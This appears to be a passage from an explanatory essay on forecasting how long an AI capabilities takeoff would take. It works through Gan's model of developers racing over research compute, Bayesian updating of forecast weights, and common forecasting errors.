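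Developers' effort can also depend on parameters that don't directly affect the speed of capability research. In the same test, developers put 50% of their compute into capability research when safety research had its baseline productivity, 95% when that productivity was a quarter lower, and 61% when it was a quarter higher. Gan's arrival formula gives takeoff periods of 18, 14.6 and 16.9 months for those shares. A forecaster who varied only the parameters of capability research would miss these differences.

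One developer's effort may also depend on another's, and the direction of that effect is uncertain. With three developers, a small cut in effort by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a company is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan assumes the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so in the main version of the model a small cut has no effect on rivals at first.

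### Three takeoff lengths

A small example shows how much each kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks that developers who put 50% of their compute into research would get through the takeoff period in 9, 18 or 36 months, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These weights are invented for illustration. For any other research share x, Gan's formula gives the length T from the full-speed length T₀:

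2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(T₀/12) − 1).

The table shows the results in months for several research shares.

| Research share | Fast technology | Middle case | Slow technology | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.0 | 14.6 | 31.2 | 16.9 |
| 50% | 9 | 18 | 36 | 20.3 |
| 25% | 11.7 | 22.1 | 41.4 | 24.3 |
| 5% | 19.9 | 33.1 | 54.4 | 35.1 |
| 1% | 30.5 | 45.6 | 67.9 | 47.4 |

Compared with a research share of 50%, a share of 25% adds about four months to the average, and a share of 95% subtracts a little over three. The three technologies are 27 months apart at a 50% share. Uncertainty about the research share, between 25% and 95%, therefore affects the forecast less than uncertainty about the technology.

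Deep cuts in research share can delay arrival much more than increases can bring it forward. Developers would have to lower their share to 3.4% to stretch the middle case to 36 months, which is how long the slow technology takes at full speed. No share could shorten the middle case to 9 months, since it would take 14.6 months even at 95%.

The formula also limits how long each cut can delay arrival. Installed compute doubles every six months, so a developer that halves its research share is back at its old research compute six months later, and arrival is delayed by at most six months. Cutting the share to a quarter delays arrival by at most a year.

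That limit depends on installed compute doubling every six months whatever the developers do. If compute doubled only every 20 months and takeoff at full speed still took 18 months, halving the research share would lengthen takeoff to 24.1 months instead of 22.1. With no growth in compute, the same cut would lengthen it to 25.5 months. Developers also decide how many chips to buy, so a full forecast should include that decision as part of their effort.

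The example probably understates the technical uncertainty. According to Gan, the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A forecaster who gave weight to those upper estimates would need a slow case much longer than 36 months.

### When fast technology brings harder racing

Each row of the table assumes the same effort whether the technology is fast or slow. But in Gan's model, developers with the fast technology choose a 95% research share if a head start is worth as much as in the main version. Raising the share to 95% in the fast case, and leaving it at 50% in the other two, shortens the fast case from 9 months to 7. The average falls by only half a month, to 19.7 months, but the chance that the takeoff period ends within eight months rises from zero to one in four.

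Linking effort to technology can change a forecast even if the probabilities of each stay the same. Suppose developers are equally likely to choose a research share of 95% or 25%. If their choice doesn't depend on the technology, the chance that takeoff finishes within nine months is 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%, and so is the chance that it takes more than 40 months. Suppose instead that the fast technology always comes with the 95% share and the slow technology always with the 25% share, while the middle case still has even odds. Both shares are still equally likely overall, but the chances of finishing within nine months and of taking more than 40 months each double to 25%.

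Some of the technical parameters are also linked to one another. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, 17% of all simulations had feedback from research taste at least as strong as in the older model behind *AI 2027*. The share was 35% among simulations that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder. This is partly because some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. The project also assumed that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in research taste.

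Kokotajlo was not sure that early milestones should be correlated with a fast takeoff. If the milestones come late, developers will have accumulated far more compute, which could make the takeoff extremely fast. Since the correlation could plausibly run in either direction, a forecaster should try more than one value for it before relying on the extremes of the forecast.

The link between technology and racing depends on what developers know. In Gan's model, developers know from the start how long the takeoff period would take at full speed. If real developers shared the forecaster's uncertainty, they would have to choose the same research share in all three cases until they learned more. If developers with the fast technology recognised it only after six months and then raised their share from 50% to 95%, they would finish in 8.2 months instead of 7.0, losing more than half of the time that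 the higher share would have saved.

Fast progress could also frighten developers or their governments into holding back, as the incidents of 2026 led to pauses. If developers with the fast technology cut their research share to 10%, the takeoff period would last 16 months, almost as long as in the middle case at full speed. Gan's result is a reason to expect harder racing, but it comes from a model in which developers care only about their own payoffs and no government intervenes.

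### Updating the weights

Suppose that outside evaluators test the leading developer six months into the takeoff period. At a 50% research share, capability F on Gan's scale from 0 to 1 follows

1 − 10^(−F) = 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^(T₀/12) − 1),

where t is the number of months so far. For the middle case at six months, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.414/1.828, or 0.204, which makes F about 0.10. The fast technology would have reached 0.34 and the slow one only 0.02.

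No test measures capability directly on this scale, so the evaluators' result is uncertain. Suppose they report a value of at least 0.2, and would do so 60% of the time with the fast technology, 30% in the middle case and 10% with the slow one. Bayes' rule changes the weights as follows.

| Full-speed takeoff period | Weight before | Chance of the report | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
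| 9 months | 25% | 60% | 0.150 | 46% |
| 18 months | 50% | 30% | 0.150 | 46% |
| 36 months | 25% | 10% | 0.025 | 8% |

At a 50% research share, this one report shortens the average takeoff period from 20.3 months to 15.2, a larger change than halving the research share would make.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the developer's research share. If a test at six months shows a capability of 0.14, the developer could have the middle technology and be spending 95% of its compute on research, or have the fast technology and be spending only 13%. Both developers will finish after 14.6 months if neither changes its share. But if the second raises its share to 95% straight after the test, it will finish after 9.7 months, while the first has almost no room to speed up. A forecaster therefore needs to update the probability of each combination of technology and research share, and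 to ask for evidence on how the developer divides its compute.

Forecasters sometimes also reweight runs using their own judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he reweighted the runs to lower these chances to 60% and 80%. He also thought the model left out ways for AI to speed up chip design, so he randomly capped each run's takeoff period at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped. To allow for unknown delays, he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum takeoff period. These adjustments are reasonable, but the final distribution partly reflects Halstead's opinions, so its agreement with his intuitions is not further evidence for them.

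### Common errors

One common mistake is to count the race twice. Developers were already racing during the years from which forecasters measured the trend, so the trend includes whatever that competition added. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a formula, fitted to OpenAI's data, that shows when an adjustment is needed:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

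Suppose that time horizons have been doubling three times a year while compute doubled twice. If compute keeps growing at that rate, horizons should keep growing eightfold a year. A forecaster who raises the horizon doubling rate by 25% "because of the race" gets 3.75 doublings, or more than 13-fold growth. The past trend already reflects the race, so only a change in the race justifies an adjustment. If developers slowed their compute growth to one doubling a year, the formula would give 1.5 horizon doublings, or 2.8-fold growth.

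The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake with AI's help in research. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its model had treated the current pace of progress as what people would achieve without AI. For example, if effective compute grows 16-fold a year with AI's help and would grow tenfold without it, growth with AI is 1.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If horizons are doubling three times a year, a model that attributes all three doublings to the tenfold growth and then adds AI's help will predict 3.6 doublings a year, which is 20% too many. The error had made the Automated Coder look closer than the model's other assumptions implied, and the project corrected it in August 2026.

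Forecasters also sometimes treat a conditional forecast as an unconditional one. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume that development proceeds at full speed. Before the project settled on that assumption in August 2026, its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. A difference between a forecast from before that date and a later one can therefore reflect a change in assumptions as well as a change in the forecasters' views.

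To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, the forecaster needs the chance that the condition holds and a second forecast for when it does not. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 if developers go at full speed and a 10% chance if they deliberately slow down. If the probability of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%.

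In November, Lifland and colleagues thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone slowed development substantially. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagreed and put the chance somewhat below 50%, without that condition. He may well be more sceptical about the technology, but the possibility of a slowdown could by itself explain a gap this size.

The last error is to report one equilibrium where several exist. Gan's computer checks confirm that no developer would gain by leaving the reported equilibria, but they don't rule out other equilibria. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, racing and restraint can both be equilibria with the same technology and payoffs. A simulation that always uses the racing equilibrium will give too narrow a range of dates, however many technical parameters it varies.

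With the original weights on the three technologies, developers who race at a 50% research share have a 75% chance of finishing the takeoff period within two years. If they instead settle on a 1% share, they would not finish in that time with any of the three technologies. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that they settle should therefore put the overall chance of finishing within two years at 0.7 × 75%, or about 53%.
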